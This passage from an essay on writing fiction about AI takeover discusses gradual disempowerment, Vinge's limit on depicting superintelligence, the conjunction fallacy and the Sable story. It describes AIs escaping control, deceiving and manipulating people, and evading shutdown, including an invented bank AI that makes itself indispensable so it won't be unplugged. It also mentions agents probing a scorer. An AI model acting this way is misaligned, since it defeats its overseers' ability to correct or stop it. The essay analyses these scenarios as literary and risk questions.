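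In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks the missing conflict is a flaw in the scenarios themselves. He objects that they show a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, whereas in history people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. This objection is a little unfair. Christiano expects populist campaigns for reform, and in one of Critch's versions people ask their governments to shut the companies down, only to learn that this would mean a civil war against everyone who depends on those companies. But the opposition gets only a sentence or two before it loses. The complaint is useful advice for writers, because they could build scenes from the strikes, bans and lawsuits that the theorists hurry past.

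### What Forster and Williamson did

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) begins long after people have handed control to a vast Machine. They live alone in underground cells, where it supplies food, music and conversation by screen. Vashti is content with this life, but her son Kuno wants to see her in person and calls the Machine wearisome. Shocked, she tells him, "You mustn't say anything against the Machine." They are the only characters with names, according to an essay in the magazine UnHerd.

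Forster explains well why nobody acts. When a jarring noise spoils the music, Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. Nothing improves, and after a while she hears the noise as part of the tune, just as people get used to foul bathwater. Each worker knows his own task but less and less about his neighbour's, until no one understands the whole. By then, as Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021) notes, people also worship the Machine.

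But the delegations all took place before the story begins, and the reviewer Editor Eric observes that Forster never explains how society got into this state or why the Machine fails. The failure also differs from the kind Critch and Kulveit describe. Forster's people die because the Machine breaks down, while Critch's companies keep working well to the end. A reader could finish Forster's story believing that better maintenance would have prevented the disaster.

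Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding*, 1947) does show the handover. Underhill sells household robots in a bad market. He finds a new shop offering perfect ones, called humanoids, with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men From Harm". They soon put him out of business and take over his home. His wife may no longer cook, because cooking is dangerous. His daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, they eventually forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. When people rebel, the humanoids operate on their brains, and Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* adds that this removes even the memory of rebellion. In the end, Underhill assures them that he is very happy.

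Williamson solves the problem of the missing scene by giving each loss its own scene. Every restriction has a sensible reason, nobody hates anybody, and the market brings about much of the takeover. The violin scene shows what automation might do to culture better than most essays do. As an account of gradual disempowerment, though, the story goes wrong by putting a single agent with a single goal in control. All the humanoids are identical and take their orders from a central transmitter on one distant planet, and their guilty inventor tries to reach its off switch. They also use force on anyone who resists. In these respects the story is closer to *Colossus* than to anything in Critch.

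### A town council, told twice

The following example is invented. A council in a town of 30,000 people delegates one decision after another to AI software. Told as a list of trends, it might go like this:

- Year 1: The software sorts requests for road and drain repairs, and the backlog disappears.
- Year 3: It also answers residents' complaints, which fall by two thirds.
- Year 5: It drafts the budget and bargains with contractors' software. The drainage engineer retires and the council doesn't replace her.
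- Year 8: Councillors vote on 900 of its recommendations and reject four.
- Year 10: Turnout in the local election is 11%, and satisfaction with the council is 94%.

This version is quick to read and easy to check, and its direction is obvious, but it is dull and nobody in it decides anything. Here is part of the same decade from one official's point of view.

Maureen Tait runs the highways desk. In the first year she has 1,100 unanswered requests and two colleagues off sick, and she asks for the software herself. Within a month she is getting home in time for dinner. In the sixth year the culvert at the end of her road floods, as it does most Novembers, and she can't find any complaint about it. Her neighbour had complained, but after a long and friendly exchange with the council's assistant he felt better and dropped the matter. The software's target was fewer open complaints, so it calmed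 him down, which cost less than hiring a digger to fix the culvert.

Tait takes this to the committee. The councillors are sympathetic and ask what it would cost to inspect the drains by hand again. The only person who could have told them has retired, so Tait asks the software. Its estimate is probably right, and it is more than the library budget. The insurer charges extra for decisions made by staff alone, and the next town lost a grant when it tried. Someone suggests adding a question about flooding to the satisfaction survey, everyone agrees, and Tait drafts the wording.

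In this version readers can see why each choice appealed to the person who made it. They also see the council repair its measure, as Christiano said people would, without bringing it any closer to the actual condition of the drains. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that once people have delegated most of the work to a vast number of AI workers, they have no alternative, and the system could stop them from taking the work back. Tait already has no alternative, but the system is not yet able to stop people from taking the work back.

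Telling the story through her has drawbacks. Some readers will conclude that a tougher clerk would have saved the town, which is why she has to be competent and has to object. The competition that drives events appears only as an insurer and a neighbouring town. A flooded road is also much less serious than the end of human control, so a longer version would need the same meeting to take place in a ministry. In the comments on *AI Fables*, a post calling for short stories about AI, one writer asked for a character who faces a threat to the world while mostly getting on with daily life, and Tait would suit that story. Writers can also do without a protagonist and rely on dates and figures, as Citrini's economic scenario and *Europe 2031* do.

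### More believable, or only less frightening?

The case for these stories is that readers don't have to imagine a mind beyond human understanding or an army of robots. Critch suggested that anyone who finds his stories easy to picture already finds market pressure realistic. A fairly senior employee of a large technology company had sent one commenter in the shell-games discussion a link to the Kulveit paper, with a message that amounted to "holy smokes, we are totally screwed".

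Other commenters there were less convinced. One had stopped reading after the summary, partly because it seemed unlikely that society would keep its structure for so long without "chaotic game-board-flips". Another found the threat vague and wanted detailed examples, and a third couldn't see how everyone would die if each AI did what its user wanted. Someone who had tried to write a concrete version put the chance of anything like it at 0.1%. There was also a complaint that the "gradual" in the name suggests decades to most people, while the process might take only a few years.

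These people already argue about AI for pleasure, so they are a poor guide to the public. The British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal offers a hint about lay opinion. Its respondents considered obsolescence slightly more likely than an uprising, and no less worrying. But the gap is small, and many people would fear obsolescence because they could lose their wages, without thinking about who runs the country. Experiments that compare messages about concrete harms with messages about extinction don't settle the question either, because gradual disempowerment starts with concrete harms and may end in extinction.

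I suspect readers believe the early steps of a gradual story and doubt the ending, and a vague ending also makes the story less frightening. For a long time, relative disempowerment looks like prosperity with short working hours, which some readers will find appealing. To alarm them, a writer has to follow Tait's town beyond the year of 94% satisfaction, to the point where someone can't get water and no office exists that could order it supplied. Christiano, Critch and Kulveit all describe this later period in much less detail than the comfortable years before it.

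## Writing a mind more intelligent than its author

An author can research spies, surgeons and murderers, but research alone isn't enough to portray a superintelligence accurately. To write a scene in which an AI makes the best possible move against a government trying to shut it down, she would have to work out that move herself. If she could do that reliably, she would be as capable as the AI, at least at defeating governments. Scholars Online's *The Sherlock Holmes Law* states the rule, "A fictional character can think no thought that the author cannot." This limit doesn't affect most fiction, because most characters are no cleverer than their authors, but it applies whenever a superintelligent character has to make a decision.

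### Campbell's letter to Vinge

The best-known account of the problem comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls describing the plot to his younger sister, who thought it sounded dull except for the part about an experimental chimpanzee. So he wrote about the chimpanzee and saved the man for a sequel. John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!".

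Vinge never wrote the sequel, but he once tried something similar. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that an author should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He later thought of writing about a superhuman who has gone senile, an option Campbell hadn't mentioned.

"Bookworm, Run!" stays just inside these limits. Norman, the chimpanzee, uses a computer as his memory but has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old. He escapes from the most secure base in America, and the general who recaptures him admits that it was mostly luck. The general then learns that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer and plan to do the same to one of their leaders, so he decides that America has to do it first. The story ends before anyone meets the resulting mind, which Vinge couldn't write.

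In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce intelligence greater than ours. He called that event the Singularity because existing models of the world would stop working there. He thought science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel it coming, since their job was to extrapolate and more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to posthuman minds, and now even interplanetary ones did. The critic Damien Broderick (2012), who calls the same event the Spike, wondered whether any future would be left for humanist fiction to model. The Alexandrian, a review site, sums up Vinge's view of what a superhuman intellect would be like as "You get something incomprehensible."

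That claim is too strong, or at least it doesn't follow from Campbell's letter. An author who can't write a character's thoughts may still know quite a lot about what the character will achieve.

### What one can predict about a stronger player

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagined watching Garry Kasparov play chess against a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell them apart by their moves. If asked to guess either man's next move, he would name whatever looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. But he believes Kasparov is the better player, by which he means that he expects Kasparov to win. He compared this to a local friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He couldn't predict a single turn, but he could be confident that they would reach the airport.

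Vingean uncertainty means being less confident about what a more intelligent agent will do but more confident about the outcome. A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* makes this precise. Before each turn of the chess computer Deep Blue, its opponent writes down how likely each legal move seems. An opponent with no idea which of 20 legal moves is coming would give each one 5%. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. On any single turn, the opponent's predictions are the same for both machines, but the opponent expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move that looks terrible, the opponent can relax, but if Deep Blue makes the same move, the opponent should assume the move has a strength they missed.

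An author can't supply a superhuman move, but she can teach readers to react to a strange move as they would to one of Deep Blue's. For example, an AI might buy a bankrupt fish cannery, which looks like a mistake until the cannery's old shipping licence turns out to matter forty pages later. When the AI then buys a disused radio mast, readers will worry without an explanation.

The comparison with chess works best when everyone knows the goal. Yudkowsky limited his claim about Kasparov to "the confines of the chess board", and his passenger can't predict where the car will end up without knowing that the friend wants to catch the flight. In stories about unfriendly superintelligence, the AI's makers often don't know what it wants. Instrumental convergence helps a little. Explorers who found a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables could tell that it moved energy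 efficiently, and that someone capable had designed it, without knowing what the energy was for. Characters in a story could likewise discover that an AI is collecting power stations long before they find out why.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay saw nothing mysterious in predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps the room at 20°C, though nobody can predict when the heating will come on. The commenter also pointed out that we trust Kasparov to win because of his track record. No superintelligence has a track record, so an author has to give her fictional superintelligence a few early victories, preferably small enough for readers to check.

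Chess is also unusual in having fixed rules, one opponent and a board that both players can see in full. Yudkowsky (2015) acknowledged part of this in *Cognitive uncontainability*, noting that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

People draw opposite conclusions from the difference. Those who worry about AI tend to think that a stronger player gains from having more options. *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain "rich" if people keep discovering better strategies in it, which is true of war and politics but not of noughts and crosses, where most adults can force a draw even against a superintelligence. Sceptics think that hidden information and luck weaken the link between skill and victory, and a much better poker player does lose plenty of hands. *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a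 more concrete concept?*, written by a lay reader, calls it "laughably unrealistic" to generalise from the chess engine Stockfish to every human activity, and suggests that people would just class such a program with calculators.

Both effects are real, and which one matters more depends on the plot. Over thousands of hands, the better poker player nearly always comes out ahead, so the chess comparison suits an AI that can recover from occasional losses. It is much weaker for an AI that has to win everything in a single coup.

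### Techniques and what they cost

An author can partly make up for the gap in intelligence by taking more time. According to *Vinge's Law*, an article on the AI reference site Arbital, the novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Similarly, an AI's instant reply to a hostile negotiator can be the best of forty drafts. But this only makes the character think faster than the author, because an extra year spent on a chapter doesn't give the author a deeper mind. Vinge called fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that a year of planning an escape takes about half a minute of their time. He could describe "strong superhumanity" only by analogy, asking whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living.

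A detective writer like Arthur Conan Doyle could decide who committed the crime, plant a telling detail in an early scene, and let Sherlock Holmes notice it. Yudkowsky lists this among three tricks that make a character seem more intelligent than the author's effort would normally allow. The author can also choose only puzzles that the character can solve, or have an idea work in the story when it merely sounds good. Yudkowsky warns that the tricks have limits, because "you cannot get something for nothing." In crime fiction, they make the world seem a little too tidy. They are a bigger problem in a story meant as a warning, because sceptics doubt that clever-sounding plans would work. If the AI's first forged email gets it into the power grid, the author has assumed what she set out to show.

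Ted Chiang's story "Understand" shows results instead of reasoning. Its narrator, Greco, becomes increasingly intelligent after a medical treatment. He reports that he has outgrown ordinary language and is designing a new one, which Chiang wisely doesn't try to reproduce. Greco's prose gets sharper as he goes on, which gives readers some evidence of his intelligence, but they have to take the rest on trust. Results with no visible reasoning look the same as magic, so a reader who doubts that intelligence could achieve them will still doubt it afterwards.

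Telling the story from the viewpoint of baffled humans is easier, because the author only has to know how people misread evidence. In "Bookworm, Run!", the general's first evidence of the chimpanzee Norman's new powers is an odd statistic. The government's central computer normally supplies about ten billion bits a day. When the figure passes a trillion and then reaches a hundred trillion, most of the technicians blame a fault in the machine. By the time anyone suspects Norman, he has absorbed everything in the government's files. The technique is also realistic, since people living near a real superintelligence might well be in the general's position. It becomes less effective in a long book, though, because characters who are still baffled after 300 pages start to look slow, and the reader never learns what the AI was doing.

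Yudkowsky reversed the roles in "That Alien Message" (2008), where humans are the superior minds. Arthur Frost's script for *That Alien Message The Animation*, which Yudkowsky reviewed, begins in a world where people as intelligent as Einstein are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern. In the original, people receive 4,194,304 bits in about a month and a half, then spend years working out what they mean. They discover that they live inside a simulation run by beings who think far more slowly than they do. The humans keep this secret, get onto the aliens' equivalent of the internet, and trick an alien into mixing the ingredients for their first machines outside the simulation, all without the aliens suspecting anything.

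Readers can follow every step because humans take it, and they can see why nobody inside the box feels wicked. But they also end up cheering for the side that stands for the AI. That side is a whole civilisation of clever people with plenty of time, which is again Vinge's weak superhumanity. The lay reader on the forum thought the animated version showed how vulnerable humans would be to aliens but didn't make superintelligence much easier to grasp. Another participant suggested a simpler reversal, in which an agency like NASA steers a robot with one command a month among aliens who experience each month as about a thirtieth of a second.

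An author can also settle for an AI that is only somewhat better than people. Ava in *Ex Machina* needs to outwit just one programmer and her maker. An AI at this level can make mistakes, worry, and even narrate the story, as one does in the novel *Crystal Society*. Sable, the AI in a takeover story by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is roughly at this level too. An author writing an AI that amounts to a thousand copies of an excellent hacker, chemist and negotiator can consult people in those professions. However, readers may decide, perhaps correctly, that a competent team could have beaten an AI this limited.

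Vinge took his own advice furthest in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). He divided the galaxy into zones that permit different degrees of intelligence, and put the superhuman minds, called Powers, in the outermost one. Human researchers open an ancient archive there and wake a hostile Power, the Blight. A ship escapes with something that might stop it and lands on a planet much deeper in the galaxy, where the Blight is weaker. Much of the novel concerns medieval politics among aliens who resemble packs of dogs, while news of the Blight arrives from a distance. Readers didn't seem to mind that distance. The book won a Hugo Award, and *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017), a review on Tor.com, lists "fearsome opponents" among its pleasures.

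Vinge invented the physics of the zones to leave room for human heroes. In notes from 2003, included in a 2013 reprint of *Technological Singularity*, he acknowledged that science-fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or keeping them away from the plot. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* uses the first trick, denial. It takes place thousands of years after hardware and software have settled into an equilibrium, as Vinge (2005) told a computing conference in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*. An author who wants to warn people about their own planet can still keep the AI offstage, but she can't use the zones, so she needs another reason why any humans are left to tell the story.

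### Characters who only seem clever

All of this is hard work, and Yudkowsky blames Hollywood's stereotype of genius on writers who try to get by with "literally zero cognitive work". One easy substitute for intelligence is general knowledge. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticises Hollywood writers for depicting intelligent characters as people who have memorised a lot of facts about science. The teenage Vinge didn't confuse the two. His character Norman can't walk past an army truck without remembering its maintenance manual and the penalty for unauthorised use, and all these facts mostly get in his way.

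Quick arithmetic is an equally weak way to show intelligence. In *Star Trek*, Mr. Spock, the cleverest person on the ship, announces very long odds against the crew's survival, and then they survive. Viewers soon stop worrying because his estimates keep turning out wrong. If they were usually right, he could frighten viewers with a number, and so could an AI character whose forecasts usually come true.

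Writers also use coldness to signal intelligence. An open letter to Hollywood in Inside Higher Ed objects to television geniuses, such as Dr. House, who are effortlessly brilliant and contemptuous of everyone else. In an AI this trait is worse than a cliché because it warns the other characters, whereas a machine that needed people's help would have every reason to be likeable. Strange Loop Canon's *Talent hits a target no one else can hit* complains instead that the geniuses in series such as *Scorpion* can spot a liar and deliver a quip but never invent or discover anything. Talking fast doesn't make a character intelligent in Bostrom's sense if it is never seen to get what it wants.

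In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a supposedly brilliant inventor asks the AI Ultron to bring about world peace, and Ultron immediately decides that the surest way is to eliminate humanity. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a better standard for villains, which is that they should notice any flaw in a plan that everyone in the audience can see. An author can apply this by asking a few blunt friends to look for flaws in the plan, then fixing the ones they find.

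Some writers leave the intelligent character's plan as it is and make everyone else stupid. Yudkowsky tried to do the opposite in his long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. According to *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, a 2025 interview, he tried to make every character "awesome". Real people don't always meet that standard, as OpenAI's slow response to the Hugging Face attack showed. But an oversight in a story needs a cause that readers can believe, such as forty false alarms earlier the same month.

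In an invented example, a bank plans to switch off an AI system on Friday, and the system finds out. In a lazy draft, it opens the electronic locks while the guard is asleep. For a better draft, the author first spends a few weeks planning the shutdown as the bank would. She asks a friend in bank security what he would do, and he says he would secretly bring the date forward, cut the network connection first, and send two people so that neither could be talked out of it alone. Then she plans the AI's side. The AI can't know which of these precautions the bank will take, so she has it spend the spring making itself useful to the payroll department. On Wednesday night, two competent people unplug the network cable, discover that 60,000 salaries won't go out in the morning, and plug it back in for one more day. This version works without making anyone stupid or requiring the AI to predict what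 the bank would do.

### Does it have to foresee everything?

Many fictional AIs predict everything, down to the minute the hero arrives. Critics can fairly say that this is a convention of fiction, like the detective who is never wrong. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, introduces the group's work on how chaos theory limits prediction. The group's main example is a pinball bouncing between disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks, and nobody can predict where the ball will go next. Even a measurement a million times finer, if physics allowed one, would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

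Lack of evidence also limits what a superintelligence can work out. "That Alien Message" claims that a sufficiently efficient mind could infer something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of video. Some early commenters on Overcoming Bias, the blog where it appeared, weren't convinced. One argued that Einstein could analyse signals so well because he had been born into a world rich in experience. Another doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, since many different alien species might have filmed the same rock. If so, the AI would have to run experiments, which take time, equipment and often people's cooperation.

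In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that the strongest argument against a Singularity was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never manage to organise it into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. Under that law, each tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same amount to software's effectiveness, and an intelligence explosion would soon fizzle out.

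The usual reply is that an AI needs only an advantage over its opponents, who can't predict everything either, rather than omniscience. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* had already used pinball to make this point. Nobody can trace the ball's path in advance, but a player who watches each bounce and uses the flippers can probably keep it from dropping straight into the hole. An AI could deal with a government in a similar way, by acting, watching what happens and trying something else. It could also look for information instead of deducing everything from first principles. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, searched for information about how a scorer worked.

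This reply handles chaos better than the other limits. Watching and correcting take time, and factories and experiments leave traces that people may notice. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* goes too far in saying that readers will be able to predict that a superintelligence will be "successful at its goals". Kasparov would probably lose to Mr. G if Kasparov started without his queen, and nobody knows how large a handicap a new AI would start with.

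These limits can help writers. An AI that waits eight months for a laboratory result, loses a data center to a flood and has to abandon its preferred plan is more believable than one that foresaw the flood. Its setbacks also give the human characters real chances to stop it, so if they fail, the author has to show how that happened.

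## Deciding how much of the takeover to spell out

Even an author who knows what her AI wants, how capable it is and what could still go wrong for it may get stuck on the chapter where it takes over a country's food supply, because she has to decide how much of the operation to describe.

If a novelist writes "By March it controlled the ports", a sceptical reader will ask how. Suppose she explains that the AI bought two shipping firms through a lawyer, blackmailed a minister and raised the dockers' pay. People have done all of these things, so readers know enough to object. The lawyer ought to check who his client is, the minister might go to the police, and the dockers might take the money and strike anyway. She can avoid these objections by giving the AI a fleet of self-assembling machines. Readers can't find a flaw in that plan because nobody knows how the machines work, but the takeover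 then looks like magic.

No amount of detail avoids all three complaints. Each new detail also makes the story less likely to come true, though it often makes the story seem more likely to readers.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a paper published in 1983. The previous July, they had questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations, both in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep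 a few high guesses from dominating.)

If both figures are right, the second can't be higher than the first. Every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension, and relations might also break down for some other reason, such as a spy scandal. Judging a detailed chain of events more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

No individual forecaster contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. Some members of the first group may not have thought of Poland, and hearing about an overlooked cause is useful. But anyone who assigns a probability of 0.47% to the invasion and suspension together should assign at least 0.47% to the suspension.

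Another of their experiments is more worrying for novelists. Students read about Mr. P., a meek importer under police investigation, and ranked several possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding included a motive, "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. An editor would tell a writer to add a motive. If the AI blackmails the minister because he is about to cancel a grain contract, the scene improves and readers believe it more, but the author has ruled out every case in which the AI had a different reason.

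Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but that they could badly mislead people who relied mainly on them to judge how probable the outcome was.

Psychologists have argued about how deep-seated the fallacy is. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, recounts the claim by Gerd Gigerenzer, a leading critic, that many such biases disappear when the questions are about frequencies. The 1983 paper gives his claim some support. When students were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Among other students, who were told about 100 men and asked how many fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. To test whether her plot is plausible, an author can ask friends to imagine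 100 worlds that build such a system, and to say in how many it takes over and in how many it takes over through the ports.

Yudkowsky described the Istanbul experiment in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, so he knew the risk when he later helped write a detailed takeover story.

### Ten steps and twenty routes

If a fictional takeover needs ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty steps it is about 12%. A reader could therefore find every step convincing even though the plot as a whole is unlikely to happen.

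Sceptics make a similar argument about AI risk in general. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, describes it in his Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. AI that surpasses humans might take a long time to arrive, longer to spread through the economy, and longer still to overcome humanity's head start. Together, these delays may put the danger a century away. Alexander calls this a reasonable reply, but finds it hard to choose numbers that don't leave at least a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare within ten years.

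The usual defence of takeover stories is that an AI would have more than one way to win. If it had twenty independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 64%. Readers could therefore reasonably disbelieve each of the twenty stories and still expect a takeover. Even a plot with 28 steps, each 90% likely to work, has about a 5% chance, so twenty plots that long would give the same result.

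People are also bad at adding up these probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman warned that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A vivid story about a takeover through the ports may therefore lead readers to overrate that route and neglect the other nineteen.

Both calculations assume that the success of one step or route doesn't change the odds of the others, which is seldom true in a story about AI. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be brilliant, with each step working 99% of the time, or mediocre, with each step working 81% of the time. To someone who doesn't know which AI it is, each step still has a 90% chance of working. But the brilliant AI will probably complete the whole plan, so the chance that ten steps in a row all work is now 51% rather than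 35%.

With a list of routes, however, shared causes lower the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose every route fails if the major governments work together against the AI, and there is a 10% chance that they don't. If they don't, each route works half the time. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds is now only about 10%, and another thousand routes wouldn't raise it above that.

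| Invented case | If independent | If they share a cause, as above |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, each with a 90% chance | 35% | 51% |
| Twenty steps, each with a 90% chance | 12% | 42% |
| Twenty routes, each with a 5% chance | 64% | 10% |

The "90%" is also ambiguous. If it means the chance that a step works given that all the earlier ones did, then multiplying is correct whether or not the steps are independent. People who make this calculation in arguments about AI don't always say whether their percentages are conditional in this way.

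The AI's chances also depend on what happens after a failure. A second, independent try at each step raises the chance of success per step from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing a ten-step plan from 35% to 90%. If the first failure gets the AI switched off, it can't try the other nineteen routes. Nobody knows the real figures, but an author can decide what her AI's routes have in common and whether it could survive getting caught, and she can show readers both.

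### The Sable story

The most discussed recent attempt to deal with the problem is the story in Part II (chapters 7 to 9) of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It comes between their case that superintelligence would kill everyone and their proposal for an international ban.

A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and sets it to work on hard mathematics problems for sixteen hours, using all the company's processors at once. Sable has aims that nobody meant to give it, and it escapes the company's control. It acquires money, computers and human helpers, some of whom believe it is their boyfriend. Then it releases an engineered disease that feels like a slight cold and later causes cancer. People need AI to look for treatments and to do the work of the sick, so they give Sable more computing power and more of the economy. For a while this just about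 works. Eventually Sable makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs anyone, and humanity dies.

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how they chose the story's details. In *Resources for Part II*, they begin by saying that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They accept that a handful of choices, each plausible by itself, soon make any particular path very unlikely, but they think the outcome is easier to predict, much as one can expect a strong chess player to win without knowing the moves. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they add that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing than one, but they had no room for them.

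Instead, they tried to show alternatives within the one story. Near the end, when Sable needs something to replace its human workers, it can use robots and automated factories or invent nanotechnology, whichever is ready sooner. This is clever, because a story with only nanotechnology would lose readers who think nanotechnology is nonsense. The website sketches three other beginnings. In one, AI learns to learn far more efficiently. In another, progress stalls for years until someone finds a better algorithm. In the third, AI improves slowly and people patch each problem as it comes up, until one ordinary day the world's AI systems have become able to push humanity aside if they work together.

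Early on, Sable uses familiar methods such as theft, hacking and flattery. The strangest technology comes in chapter 9, with molecular machines and an AI that takes stars apart for fuel. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* concedes that each of these devices is speculative, but says it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of what physics allows. Putting these devices last limits the damage to the story's credibility, because a reader who rejects the molecular machines has already seen humanity lose. One reviewer still mocked the machines' diamond-like strength as a "Yudkowsky classic".

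They also slowed the story down because they expected readers to find a faster version less plausible. According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the start of chapter 7 to chapter 9, which they consider entirely plausible. They set the story in the near future because a later date would have meant inventing decades of history irrelevant to their point.

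Galvanic's caution is deliberate as well. The website has one page called *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* and another called *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, so evidently no level of competence would have pleased everybody. The first page explains that if a reckless company had lost control of Sable, readers could have blamed the authors' cynicism about AI companies. The second says that real companies would make more mistakes than Galvanic, and stupider ones. This choice is probably the easiest to copy. Making the humans competent gives readers one less reason to dismiss the story, and it sacrifices little accuracy because a careless company would only have lost sooner.

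All this led Yudkowsky and Soares to call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They use "realistic" to mean resembling real history, with its pointless oddities, rather than accurate about causes. Their example is a headline in which Galvanic launches a pornographic anime companion and wins a defence contract while its most advanced chatbot is calling itself Adolf Hitler. Readers would have rejected it, they say, but it is roughly what happened to xAI and its chatbot Grok. A writer who wants to be believed has to leave out most of what makes real events hard to believe.

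### What the reviewers objected to

Alexander recommended the book to ordinary readers but disliked the story. He had joined the *AI 2027* team because he thought they had found a way to write about superintelligence without sounding like bad science fiction, closer to *The Martian* than to *Star Wars*. He thought the Sable story was a step backwards, into "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". Each new twist, he wrote, gives readers a chance to say "I dunno, sounds kind of crazy". He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were still answering critics from 2005, who said that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or hand it the economy. That would explain why Sable has to gain power through hacking and plague, even though companies now give AI that access and control because it makes business sense.

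He is right about the twists, and the point about handing things over looks stronger every year. But he was comparing Sable with his own project, and a dull step isn't necessarily probable. Twenty dull steps in a row are as unlikely as twenty dramatic ones with the same odds, and readers are less likely to notice.

Alexander objected more seriously to the book's invented "parallel scaling law", which makes Sable much more capable the more processors it runs on. He knew of nothing like it. He didn't find it especially implausible, but it lets a single AI go from safe to dangerous almost overnight, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, where otherwise many competing AIs might improve over several years, as he expects. He argued that they should have defended the law at length if they think it's likely, and that if they don't, it looks like a way to "rig the game in their favor".

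On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the broader question *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* They say that ChatGPT and the Go program AlphaGo were each more or less alone in their class when they came out, and their best guess is that some later AI will pull ahead in a more important way. They also admit that one AI is easier to write, since several would have filled the story with factional politics, and they don't think it matters to the victims whether one AI or a coalition pushes them aside.

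A 40-minute film by AI in Context, which retells the Sable story and covers the book's main arguments, is a rough test of whether the plot needs the invented scaling law. AI in Context lists its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The film drops the scaling law and has Sable run as many separate copies of something like today's language models, and the plot still works. The separate copies also seem realistic in light of later events, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were hundreds of separate programs rather than one enormous mind. A rewritten story can show that the plot doesn't need the invention, but not that real events would follow the plot.

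In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier replies that "details matter." She worries about superintelligence herself, but thinks that slightly different takeover stories call for very different policies. If a single AI will suddenly outclass everything else, studying today's systems won't help much and strict limits on computer chips make sense. If AIs improve gradually, people will have chances to catch them misbehaving and learn from it. The book's story relies on a sudden leap, and by her count the introduction covers that idea in two sentences. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast leap, but she wasn't persuaded.

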